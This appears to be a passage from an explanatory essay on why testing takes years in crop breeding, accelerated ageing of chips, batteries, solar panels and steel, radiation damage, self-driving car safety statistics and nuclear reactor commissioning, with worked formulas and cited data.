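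Simulation might replace a second or third season of field trials for varieties that resemble well-tested ones. Nobody seems to have shown that growers would lose nothing as a result, and the only direct way to find out is to compare the varieties chosen by simulation with the results of several more years of harvests.

### Trees

Breeders of fruit and forest trees face the same problems over longer periods. An apple seedling typically takes four to eight years to flower, and breeders then need several more crops to judge its fruit. The University of Minnesota crossed the parents of the Honeycrisp apple in 1960 and released the variety in 1991. Washington State University's Cosmic Crisp apple reached shops in 2019, 22 years after its cross in 1997.

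Unlike wheat breeders, apple breeders don't need a variety to breed true, because they copy a good tree by grafting its shoots onto other roots. A single outstanding seedling can become a variety without generations of self-pollination, but combining several traits still takes repeated crosses, each of which involves waiting for trees to flower.

Researchers have shortened that wait by genetically modifying trees to flower earlier. A German and Swiss team used apple trees with an added birch gene that makes them flower within months. They bred in resistance to fire blight, a bacterial disease, and reached the fifth generation in seven years, compared with at least 20 for ordinary seedlings. About half the offspring of such a tree don't inherit the birch gene, so the final variety need not contain it. In 2023 researchers at the University of Georgia edited poplars to flower in three to four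 months instead of seven to ten years.

Early flowering does not show how a tree will grow. Loblolly pines, which supply much of the timber in the southern United States, often grow for 25 years or more before harvest. Breeders commonly choose parent trees when they are about six years old, because early growth predicts later growth reasonably well. They can rely on this prediction only because earlier foresters waited long enough to check it, as with a surrogate endpoint in medicine. An apple grower who plants an orchard for 20 years takes a larger risk than a wheat farmer, who can switch varieties after one bad harvest.

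### Approval of modified and edited crops

Genetically modified crops, which usually carry a gene from another species, face an additional wait for regulatory approval. The agricultural economists Richard Smart, Matthias Blum and Justus Wesseler found that the time from the first US field trial to approval averaged 1,321 days (3.6 years) in 1988–1997 and 2,467 days (6.8 years) in 1998–2015. Plants grew no more slowly in the later period, so most of the increase must have come from regulators' requirements and companies' responses to them. In the European Union, approval took an average of 4.8 years from application. In an industry survey by the consultancy AgbioInvestor, the whole process from discovery to launch took 16.5 years for traits introduced between 2017 and 2022.

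Export markets can add further delay. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant wheat called HB4 in 2020, but farmers could not sell it commercially until Brazil, which buys much of Argentina's wheat, agreed to accept it. Full commercial approval followed in 2022. The United States cleared the same wheat for planting in 2024.

Several governments have since loosened the rules for gene-edited plants whose changes could also have arisen through ordinary breeding. England's new system took effect in November 2025, and EU negotiators agreed the following month to exempt many such plants from most of the rules for genetically modified organisms. In the United States, however, a federal court struck down the 2020 regulations that had exempted many edited plants in December 2024, and the Department of Agriculture returned for a time to its older procedure.

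These changes remove paperwork and legal uncertainty, which may save years for a trait that would otherwise have needed full approval. Breeders still have to wait for each growing season, and a gene-edited wheat in England must pass at least two years of official trials before anyone can sell its seed. The growers' organisation AHDB then tests the most promising varieties further, because farmers want to know which of the many varieties they can legally buy will be profitable.

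## Batteries, solar panels and steel: testing for decades of wear

Unlike wheat breeders, who have to wait for each season to pass, engineers can often speed up the wear they want to measure. In accelerated ageing, they heat a material, load it heavily or use it around the clock, then calculate how long the same wear would take in normal use. They depend on this method because they develop a product in a few years but have to promise that it will last for 10, 25 or even 80. As with a surrogate endpoint in medicine, the early result is useful only if it predicts the later one.

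### The Arrhenius equation

Heat is the most common way to speed up a test, because many kinds of wear are chemical reactions. As a rule of thumb, a reaction runs about twice as fast for every 10 °C. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed a more exact formula in 1889:

rate = A × e^(−Ea / kT)

T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), k is Boltzmann's constant (0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin), and A is a constant for the particular reaction. Ea is the activation energy, the minimum energy molecules need to react. Heating a material increases the share of molecules that have this much energy. The higher the activation energy, the more a given rise in temperature speeds up the reaction.

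Dividing the rate in the test by the rate in normal use gives the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = e^((Ea / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test))

In a standard electronics test, manufacturers run chips at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* assumes an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts (eV) and normal use at 55 °C. Under those assumptions, chips age 77 times as fast in the test as in normal use, so the test represents about 8.9 years of wear. If the true activation energy is 0.5 eV, they age only 22 times as fast, and the test represents 2.6 years. According to Texas Instruments, manufacturers instead test most modern chips at 150 °C for 300 hours.

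| Test | Equivalent at 55 °C if Ea is 0.7 eV | Equivalent at 55 °C if Ea is 0.5 eV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 hours at 125 °C | 8.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 300 hours at 150 °C | 8.9 years | 1.8 years |

The hotter test saves a month, but a mistake in the activation energy would overstate the chip's tested life almost fivefold, compared with three and a half times for the cooler test. Testing more chips does not reduce this error. It gives a better estimate of how many will fail within the equivalent period, but no information about what might fail later.

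Engineers also need to know which kind of wear will end the product's life. If a chip can fail through two reactions, the one with the higher activation energy may cause nearly all the failures at 125 °C and the other nearly all of them at 55 °C. A test at 125 °C would then measure the wrong reaction for a chip used at 55 °C. Texas Instruments calls the Arrhenius equation "simple, but remarkably accurate". All About Circuits reports that Linear Technology, another chip maker, called it "a deliberate lie" when used to predict the slow drift of voltage references (chips that supply a steady voltage). Both could be right, since such drift does not have to come from a single chemical reaction.

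When Sweden's nuclear operators use the Arrhenius equation to plan ageing tests on cable insulation and other plastics, they limit the acceleration factor to 250 unless other studies support a higher one. They hope to run their plants for up to 80 years, and at that limit a test can simulate 80 years of ageing in 117 days. If a plastic's activation energy is unknown, they assume 0.8 eV. For *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies* (2026), Jacobson and Celina consulted specialists in Europe and the Americas and found no general agreement on a method or a limit. Too much heat can soften or melt a plastic, which changes how it degrades. It can also make the surface use up oxygen before it can seep further in, so the inside of a thick sample barely ages.

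Engineers can also test with stresses other than heat. The statisticians Escobar and Meeker (2007) review models for several, including high voltage and light, but these models also require engineers to extrapolate from harsh conditions to mild ones.

### Predicting how many charges a battery will last

Lithium-ion batteries wear out in two ways. Charging and discharging cause cycle ageing, while calendar ageing happens even when a battery is not in use. Laboratories can speed up cycle ageing by charging and discharging the battery without pause. A car with a range of 400 km that travels 15,000 km a year uses fewer than 40 full charges a year, so it would take more than 26 years to reach 1,000 cycles. A laboratory can reach that number in a few months to a few years.

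Battery testing is still slow for someone comparing hundreds of designs. Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, tried to predict a battery's life from its first 100 cycles. They charged 124 batteries of one commercial model quickly, in 72 different ways, and ran them until their capacity fell to 80% of its nominal value. The batteries lasted between 150 and about 2,300 cycles.

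Capacity alone gave almost no early warning. After 100 cycles, 81% of the batteries held slightly more charge than at the start. The researchers instead compared the curves of falling voltage during discharge at cycles 10 and 100. Batteries whose curves had changed more unevenly tended to fail sooner. A likely reason is that part of the negative electrode stops working early on. The electrode can hold more lithium than the battery needs, so at first the battery loses no capacity. Once that excess is gone, metallic lithium starts to build up during charging and capacity falls quickly.

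Severson and colleagues used data from the first 100 cycles to predict batteries' cycle life with an average error of 9.1%. Guessing the average life for every battery would have given errors of 30% to 36%. With data from only five cycles, they could sort batteries into short-lived and long-lived groups with an error of 4.9%. The test was fairly strict, since the researchers cycled 40 of the batteries only after building the model.

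Many of the same researchers then used early prediction to search for better charging protocols. Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, considered 224 protocols for charging a battery to 80% in ten minutes. Their equipment held 48 batteries, and running one to failure took about 40 days. Testing every protocol three times would have taken 14 batches, or about 560 days. Instead, the team stopped each battery after 100 cycles, which took four days, and an algorithm used the predicted lifetimes to choose which protocols to test next. The team finished in four rounds, or 16 days, without testing 117 of the protocols.

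Most of the saving came from shortening the tests. At four days each, all 14 batches would have taken 56 days, about a tenth of the time full-length tests would have taken. Choosing the protocols well made the search another three and a half times faster.

The researchers checked nine protocols by running five batteries on each to failure. The search had ranked the protocols mostly correctly, and batteries on its top three lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for protocols based on earlier publications. But the model tended to overestimate battery life, probably because these batteries had been in storage longer than the ones in its training data. That data came from 41 batteries that the earlier project had run to failure, so part of the waiting took place before the 16 days began.

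Both studies used a single battery model. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed the harder problem of predicting the life of new designs from data on old ones. The researchers trained their system on public data from small cylindrical batteries and tested it on 123 large, flat ones of eight types. Using data from 50 cycles of about half the test batteries, the system predicted average cycle life with an error of 7.2%. The researchers estimate that this method would take 33 days, compared with 1,333 days to test all 123 batteries in full.

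*Nature* published the work in February 2026. Farasis, a battery company, funded it and supplied the test batteries, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days' data* (2026). The researchers counted a battery's life as over when it fell to 90% of its original capacity. Most of the test batteries lost capacity faster as they aged, so predicting when they would reach 80% is probably harder. The system's typical error was 142 cycles for batteries it had no test data for, compared with 56 for batteries with 50 cycles of data.

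Other researchers are trying to build one model for many kinds of battery. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) describes such a model, which needs data from at most 100 cycles of a new battery. The main difficulty is the scarcity of data on full lifetimes, which also vary a lot between materials, factories and ways of using the battery. These data accumulate only as fast as laboratories wear out batteries. Che, Schaeffer and colleagues, who include three of Severson's co-authors, still call predicting cycle life "a central challenge" in *Battery aging assessment* (2026).

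The laboratory cycles may not resemble driving, either. Tests usually discharge a battery at a constant current, whereas the current in a car keeps changing. Geslin, Xu and colleagues found in *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* (2024) that batteries lasted up to 38% more cycles under realistic patterns with the same average current, so the standard test had underestimated their lifetime.

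### Batteries at rest

An electric car is parked about 90% of the time, so calendar ageing, the wear that occurs even when a battery is idle, matters a great deal. Testers have to speed it up with heat, because using the battery more wouldn't work. Lam, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of insights*, tested this method on 232 commercial batteries stored at various temperatures for up to 13 years. For one Panasonic type, they used the wear at 45 °C and 60 °C to predict when batteries at 24 °C would fall to 90% of their original capacity. The Arrhenius equation gave 128 weeks, but the batteries lasted 231. A company relying on the prediction might have rejected a good battery.

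The researchers also tried to predict when the batteries would reach the end of their lives by extending the early part of the 24 °C curve. With a simple formula, they needed almost five years of data, about 90% of the batteries' lives, to get within half a year for 90% of the batteries. They expect more advanced models to need less data. But they found that similar batteries from the same manufacturer could respond quite differently to temperature, so a model that fits one type may not fit another.

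Tests at high temperatures give good predictions in some cases. *Theory of SEI Formation in Rechargeable Batteries* (2012) modelled the layer that grows on a battery's negative electrode. Using data from six months at 30–60 °C, the model predicted the capacity lost over 14.5 months at 15 °C reasonably well. Car buyers care about ten years or more, which requires a much longer extrapolation. Engineers also have to match the charge level in the test to the level in use. In simulations in *Linking Calendar and Cycle Ageing in Lithium-Ion Batteries through Consistent Parameterisation* (2026), a full battery at 10 °C lost more capacity in a year than one at 30% charge did at 40 °C.

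The problem is more pressing for new materials. Silicon electrodes can store nearly ten times as much charge as today's graphite ones, but they often degrade faster at rest. In February 2026 the University of Maryland reported that the share of charge recovered in each cycle can be an early sign of how well some silicon batteries will keep in storage. This measure works only if the protective layer on the electrode dissolves slowly, so researchers can use it to discard poor candidates but still need storage tests for the rest.

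### Solar panels

A typical solar panel loses around 0.5% of its output a year. After one year outdoors, the loss is often smaller than the measurement error, so owners need several years of data to tell a good panel from a mediocre one. Manufacturers nevertheless offer 25- or 30-year warranties, usually promising that the panel will still produce at least 80% to 87% of its original power.

Before selling a solar panel, manufacturers put samples through the tests in an international standard, IEC 61215. Some panels go through 200 temperature cycles between −40 °C and 85 °C. Others spend 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity. Further tests expose panels to hailstones, heavy loads and a dose of ultraviolet light equivalent to only about two to four months of sunshine. A panel generally passes if it loses no more than 5% of its power. The programme takes a few months.

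The tests are mainly meant to catch designs that would fail in their first years, and they do this well, but they do not show that a panel will last 25 years. Manufacturers base their warranties partly on older panels of similar design, some of which have worked for more than 30 years. A warranty is also a financial promise that a company can make before it knows how long its panels will last, and it is worth little if the company goes bankrupt.

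Standard tests can miss problems with a solar panel's backsheet, the plastic layer that protects the rear of the panel and keeps people away from live parts. From about 2010, several manufacturers used a new type with three layers of polyamide, a kind of nylon. The panels passed the tests, but many of their backsheets cracked after roughly four to seven years outdoors. Moisture got in, causing electrical faults and a risk of shocks, and owners had to repair or replace large numbers of panels.

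The standard applies most stresses one at a time, but these cracks came from sunlight, heat, moisture and mechanical strain acting together. Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory later reproduced the cracks within months in a chamber that combined these stresses. Testing in such a chamber might have revealed the problem before the panels went on sale. But the researchers already knew which failure to look for, and choosing the right combination of stresses is harder when nobody has seen the failure.

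This matters most for perovskites, a family of crystals that can make solar cells cheaper to produce or, in a layer on top of silicon, more efficient. Perovskites are sensitive to moisture, heat and light, and charged atoms move inside them during operation. Some of the damage heals in the dark, so a test under constant light can give a different result from one with days and nights. Researchers have therefore agreed on additional tests that alternate light and darkness.

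Some perovskite panels have passed IEC 61215. The British company Oxford PV shipped its first commercial perovskite-silicon panels in 2024, so by late 2026 they had been in use for about two years. Perovskite manufacturers don't have decades of older panels to compare new ones with, as silicon manufacturers do, and the acceleration factors used for perovskite panels are largely unconfirmed.

### Steel under load

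Steel pipes in a power station carry steam at 550–600 °C for decades. At such temperatures, steel under a constant load slowly stretches and eventually breaks, a process called creep. Engineers measure creep by hanging a weight on a heated sample and waiting. Design rules commonly use the stress that would break a steel after 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science has run many tests of that length, and one lasted more than 40 years.

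Most engineers cannot wait so long, so they test at higher temperatures. Creep depends on atoms moving through the metal, which follows the Arrhenius equation fairly closely. If the time to break is inversely proportional to the creep rate, the logarithm of that time is a constant plus a term proportional to 1/T. In 1952 Frank Larson and James Miller of General Electric rearranged this into a single number:

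P = T × (C + log₁₀ t)

T is the temperature in kelvin and t is the number of hours until the sample breaks. C is a constant, usually about 20 for steel. The Larson-Miller parameter, P, depends on the stress but not on the temperature, so a short test at high temperature should give the same P as a long one at a lower temperature and the same stress.

Suppose a sample breaks after 4,430 hours, about six months, at 650 °C. P is then about 21,830, and the formula gives 100,000 hours for the same load at 600 °C. Testing 50 °C hotter has therefore cut an 11-year test to six months. But if C is really 15, the sample would last only 52,000 hours (6 years) at 600 °C, and if C is 25, it would last 193,000 hours (22 years).

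Metals can also change their structure during a long test. In the 1980s and 1990s, metallurgists developed steels with 9–12% chromium that owed much of their strength to very fine particles. Over tens of thousands of hours, some of these particles dissolved and coarser ones replaced them, which weakened the steel. Short tests ended before this had much effect. Early estimates were that one of these steels, grade 92, could bear a stress of about 130 megapascals for 100,000 hours at 600 °C. By 2005, after longer tests, European specialists had lowered the figure to 113.

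European guidance advises against extrapolating to more than three times the length of the longest tests. A claim about 100,000 hours then needs tests of almost four years, and one about 300,000 hours needs more than 11. Approval can add to this. The Idaho National Laboratory and its partners spent about 12 years getting a nickel alloy called Alloy 617 into the US design code for high-temperature reactors, and succeeded in 2019. Part of that time went to committee work, but the committee also needed long creep tests.

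### Radiation damage

In a nuclear reactor, neutrons knock atoms in the surrounding metal out of place. Most fall back into a gap, but the rest can make the metal brittle or cause it to swell. Engineers measure the dose in displacements per atom (dpa). At 1 dpa, each atom has been knocked out of place once on average.

In the 1960s, researchers examining steel from the Dounreay fast reactor in Scotland found that it had filled with tiny holes and expanded. Reactor designers had not expected this, and researchers in many later programmes spent years looking for steels that swell less.

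Raising the temperature is a poor way to speed up such a test. Heat helps displaced atoms move and some of the damage heal, but it does not knock more atoms out of place. The steel has to receive neutrons faster, and few reactors can supply them at a much higher rate. Operators of ordinary power reactors put steel samples inside the vessel, slightly closer to the fuel than the vessel wall, and remove some every few years. These samples typically receive neutrons one to three times as fast as the wall, so they give a useful warning under fairly realistic conditions.

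Materials for fusion reactors are harder to test because no existing neutron source matches the conditions inside one. Fusion neutrons carry several times as much energy as most fission neutrons, and they create much more helium inside steel, which can make it swell or crack. Europe plans to build a test facility, IFMIF-DONES, near Granada in Spain. It will fire deuterons (nuclei of heavy hydrogen) at flowing liquid lithium to produce neutrons with roughly the right energies. Its designers expect it to start operating in the mid-2030s.

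The facility is planned to expose samples to 20–30 dpa in about two and a half years, in a test volume of about a third of a litre. The inner wall of a fusion power plant might receive around 10 dpa in a year at full power, so the samples would age at about the same speed as the wall. The facility can therefore save time mainly by starting before the first power plants do. Engineers could also build an early plant with replaceable walls and learn from the used ones, but they would be less certain how long the first walls would last.

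Ion beams are far faster. An accelerator can fire charged atoms into a metal and produce 100 dpa in a few days. But the ions usually penetrate only a few thousandths of a millimetre, so the damaged layer is too thin for an ordinary strength test. Damage also builds up perhaps a thousand times faster than in a reactor, so displaced atoms have less time to move between collisions. Researchers partly compensate by making the metal hotter, and they add helium separately.

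In 2014 a team led by Gary Was at the University of Michigan compared reactor and ion-beam damage in the same batch of steel. One piece had spent about seven years in a US fast reactor at 443 °C and received 155 dpa. The team added helium to another piece and bombarded it with iron ions at 460 °C, which reproduced most of the reactor damage, including the size and number of the holes. The best match came at 188 dpa, a dose the researchers could identify only by comparison with the reactor sample.

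## Self-driving cars: proving safety by distance driven

Fatal crashes are so rare that the maker of a self-driving car may wait years to learn whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Steel and solar panels also take years to test, but that is because they have to age before engineers can see how they wear out. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, or about one every 92 million miles. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year would need about 6,800 years to cover that distance.

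### How many miles are enough

Suppose p is the chance of a death in any one mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, its owner needs a death-free distance that a fleet with the human death rate would complete only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so:

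n = 3 / p

At the human rate, n is about 275 million miles. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the US research institute RAND, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. It seemed unattainable at the time because Google's self-driving fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years.

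Each death increases the required distance, because over a shorter distance so few deaths could be due to luck. The fleet must drive about 435 million miles if there is one death, 580 million if there are two and 710 million if there are three.

As with cancer drugs, a small improvement takes much longer to prove than a large one. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. But chance typically moves a count of 43 by six or seven in either direction, so the fleet would have only a 50% chance of passing the test. Raising that to 80% takes about 11 billion miles. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would have a better than 80% chance of passing after 580 million miles.

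Doubling the number of cars halves each of these waits. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported in 2026 that its driverless taxis were covering more than 4 million miles a week, almost ten times as far as RAND's 100 hypothetical cars. It needed around 3,000 vehicles to do this because taxis spend much of the day charging or waiting for passengers.

| What the fleet has to show | Miles | 100 cars, day and night | Waymo's pace in 2026 | Ten times Waymo's pace |
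| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than humans, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months | 7 weeks |
| 20% fewer deaths (50% chance of passing) | 5 billion | 225 years | 24 years | 2.4 years |
| Its own death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years | 4.2 years |

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to US regulators with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. It counts crashes regardless of fault, for both Waymo and human drivers.

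The counts below follow from Waymo's published rates. The 95% confidence intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

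Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its estimate of human drivers' injury-crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, has independently checked Waymo's record. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied its first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. Waymo has to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so they read every crash description and counted only the crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). Nearly half of the cars in those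 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain the whole benefit, since it doesn't affect how often airbags open.

The 50 million miles were too few to settle some questions, such as whether Waymo's cars crashed with cyclists less often than human drivers did. Waymo had three such crashes, and its rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. By June 2026, Waymo had counted nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

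Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion, and Waymo reports them only together with serious injuries. Its cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by June. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned off the road to park, and the impact threw the rider in front of another vehicle (Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes the crash). Neither death looks like the software's fault, but the figures for human drivers include crashes they didn't cause, so a fair comparison has to count both deaths. With two deaths, Waymo would need the 580 million miles for a firm conclusion, about twice what it had driven.

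RAND's national rate may be too strict a standard, however. It counts each death once, whereas a comparison of individual vehicles counts a fatal crash between two cars twice, once for each car. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human-driven vehicles in Waymo's cities were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, even without freeways. Against that rate, two fatal crashes would be few enough to show that Waymo's rate was lower after about 290 million miles, and three after about 350 million. The count could rise from two to three because, according to CBS News, a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and he struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. The human figures also include roads with higher speed limits than those Waymo's cars mostly used, and crashes on faster roads are more likely to kill. In January, Zipper (2026) wrote in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis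 Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the safety case remained unproven. That now seems wrong for injuries, but it was still a fair description of the June data on deaths.

### Which miles count

The calculation is valid only if the same software drove every mile. Waymo changes its software often, and its published totals combine miles from all versions. The fleet has grown so fast that more than half of the miles date from after September 2025, which reduces the problem. But an update can introduce a new fault, in which case the earlier miles are no evidence that the new version is safe.

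With a large fleet, a company can check each version separately, at least for the more common crashes. Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month. Over that distance, human drivers would have around 65 injury crashes and Waymo about 12. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, there would be about 23, enough for the company to notice that something was probably wrong. But it might not notice a doubling of the death rate for years.

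Cars that share software can also fail together. In April 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fault like this might go undetected for 100 million ordinary miles and then affect hundreds of cars in an hour. The formula n = 3 / p treats miles as independent, so it understates how much driving is needed to rule out such failures.

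Miles driven in one place also may not show how safe the cars are in another. In Atlanta, which has its own road layouts and traffic, Waymo had 87% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 8.6 million miles. That is good evidence that its driving carries over to another warm city. It had no crashes with serious injuries there, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, so that could easily be luck. None of the five cities gets much snow, and no number of miles in Phoenix can show how the cars handle ice.

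The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and reflects the parts of the city where its taxis work, while the lower figure is an average for the whole urban area. Waymo's method seems better suited to judging a taxi service, but its 90% reduction for San Francisco depends on the benchmark and is not a direct measurement. Both benchmarks also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating them shows that replacing the average driver would help, but not that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person.

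Waymo's crash comparison also excludes some harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison leaves out this crash because nothing touched the Waymo.

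Outsiders can do these calculations only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. No US rule requires other companies to do the same. Tesla blacks out its crash descriptions in the public reports. Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, according to Understanding AI.

### Simulation and test tracks

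Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving alone before they sold rides to the public. The main additional method is simulation. In the simplest kind, engineers replay a scene a car has recorded and let new software drive through it. They can rerun thousands of difficult moments overnight to check that the car doesn't handle any of them worse after an update.

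Replay also gets more information out of each real mile. When a safety driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done if left alone. In 2020 Waymo reported 18 real collisions in just over 6 million miles around Phoenix, and 29 more that its simulations indicated would have happened without a takeover. However, recorded traffic cannot react to what the new software does. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recorded car behind will drive into it, although a real driver might have slowed down. The simulator therefore needs a model of how other people respond, and the accuracy of its results depends on that model.

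Simulation can also make rare situations common. Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously once every 10 million miles. A simulator can make this happen once every 1,000 miles and count each resulting crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The crash rate stays the same on average, but engineers need far fewer miles to estimate it. In 2023 Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan reported that a method of this kind, which trains the surrounding vehicles to drive dangerously at critical moments, sped up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times. To weight the crashes correctly, engineers need to know how often real drivers make each dangerous move, which they can learn only from real roads.

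On a closed track, engineers can repeatedly move a dummy out from behind a parked van into a car's path. This tests real brakes, tyres and sensors, which a simulator might model badly, but a track has room for only a few kinds of situation.

In 2020 a team led by the computer scientist Daniel Fremont checked how well simulated results match real ones by running pedestrian-crossing tests in a simulator and then repeating a selection on a track with a real self-driving car. About 93% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but only about 62% of those that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe on the track. The simulator was therefore useful for finding situations worth testing, but an error rate of 7% is far too high for estimating something that happens once in 92 million miles. However, the tests were few, and today's simulators are much better.

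Waymo's road record allows another rough check of simulation. Its researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In every crash it could neither avoid nor soften, another vehicle hit it from behind. On real roads, Waymo has since reported 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes and found that 48 were rear-end collisions into a Waymo. So the simulation correctly identified the kind of crash that would remain. This does not show that it can predict a crash rate, and Waymo ran both the simulator and the cars.

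Neither simulation nor mileage has caught every problem in advance. In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles and billions of simulated ones, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

### Why a bigger fleet helps so much

Cars can drive test miles simultaneously, so a larger fleet collects safety data sooner. Three thousand taxis collect as much driving in a day as one taxi would in eight years. The wait for road safety data fell from decades to months once Waymo had enough cars, much as extra participants would have brought forward the infections in a vaccine trial. Adding solar panels to a test does not shorten the wait to see how they age, because three thousand panels are all still one day old after a day on a roof.

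Waymo had to carry passengers to collect the data so quickly, which exposed them and other road users to a risk that no one could yet measure well. Waymo defends this by citing a later RAND model, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

A bigger fleet does not shorten every part of the test. Snow tests in Minneapolis have to wait for winter, although a company could send some cars to the southern hemisphere in July. Cameras and laser sensors also age, and a fault caused by five years of wear will take about five years to appear unless engineers can reproduce the wear in a laboratory.

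## Nuclear reactors and process plants: from finished building to full output

The owner of a new nuclear reactor has to test it in a set order, because it would be reckless to run it at full power before seeing how it behaves at half power. The owner also has only one machine to test, whereas a company with thousands of identical cars can test them all at once. Commissioning, as this testing and stepwise start-up is called, took between eight and 25 months from fuel loading at four recent reactors in the United States, Finland and France. China has started reactors of the same two designs in about four months, so physics accounts for only a small part of the wait.

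### How a reactor starts up

Engineers first test the reactor without fuel. In the cold test, they fill the main cooling circuit with water and raise the pressure well above its working level to look for leaks and weak welds. In the hot test, they run the coolant pumps until friction has heated the water to about 300 °C, then try out the valves, pumps and safety systems under normal operating conditions. Nothing is radioactive yet, so workers can open and repair whatever fails.

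Operators then load the fuel under water, one assembly at a time. The EPR, the large European design used at Olkiluoto in Finland and Flamanville in France, holds 241 assemblies. After closing the vessel, operators repeat many of the earlier tests and check that the control rods, which absorb neutrons, drop into the core within seconds.

To start the chain reaction, operators slowly pull out control rods and dilute the boron in the water, which also absorbs neutrons. They are trying to raise k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. While k is below 1, every chain dies out, but the core still multiplies the neutrons from a small starting source:

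multiplication = 1 / (1 − k)

The neutron count is ten times the source level when k is 0.9, and a hundred times when k is 0.99. It also takes longer to settle as k approaches 1, so operators take smaller steps and wait after each one. When k reaches 1, the reaction sustains itself.

The reactor then joins the grid at low power, and operators raise its output in stages. At Flamanville these were 25%, 60%, 80% and 100%, according to *La centrale nucléaire de Flamanville* (2026) by EDF, the French state power company. EDF needed the regulator's permission to go above 25% and again to go above 80%. At 60%, staff disconnected the reactor from the grid while it kept powering its own equipment. They also shut down the turbine suddenly and changed the output quickly. They planned similar tests at 100%, since a pipe that is steady at 60% of full flow may shake at 100%.

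Some of this has to take time. Thick steel can crack if it heats unevenly, so operators limit how fast they warm the vessel, and they raise the power of new fuel by only a few percentage points an hour. Fission also produces xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, and its level takes about two days to settle after each change in power. Heating the circuit, loading the fuel, raising the power and waiting for xenon at four levels together take roughly two weeks. The tests take longer, but their number and the pauses for review depend on procedure. A careful owner would pause at several levels even without a regulator, because a fault at 25% power usually does less damage than the same fault at 100%. The rest of the time is spent repairing faults that the tests reveal.

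### Vogtle, Olkiluoto and Flamanville

| | Vogtle 3 (US) | Vogtle 4 (US) | Olkiluoto 3 (Finland) | Flamanville 3 (France) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | AP1000 | AP1000 | EPR | EPR |
| Fuel loading starts | 14 Oct 2022 | 17 Aug 2023 | 27 Mar 2021 | 8 May 2024 |
| First chain reaction | 6 Mar 2023 | 14 Feb 2024 | 21 Dec 2021 | 3 Sep 2024 |
| Grid connection | 1 Apr 2023 | 1 Mar 2024 | 12 Mar 2022 | 21 Dec 2024 |
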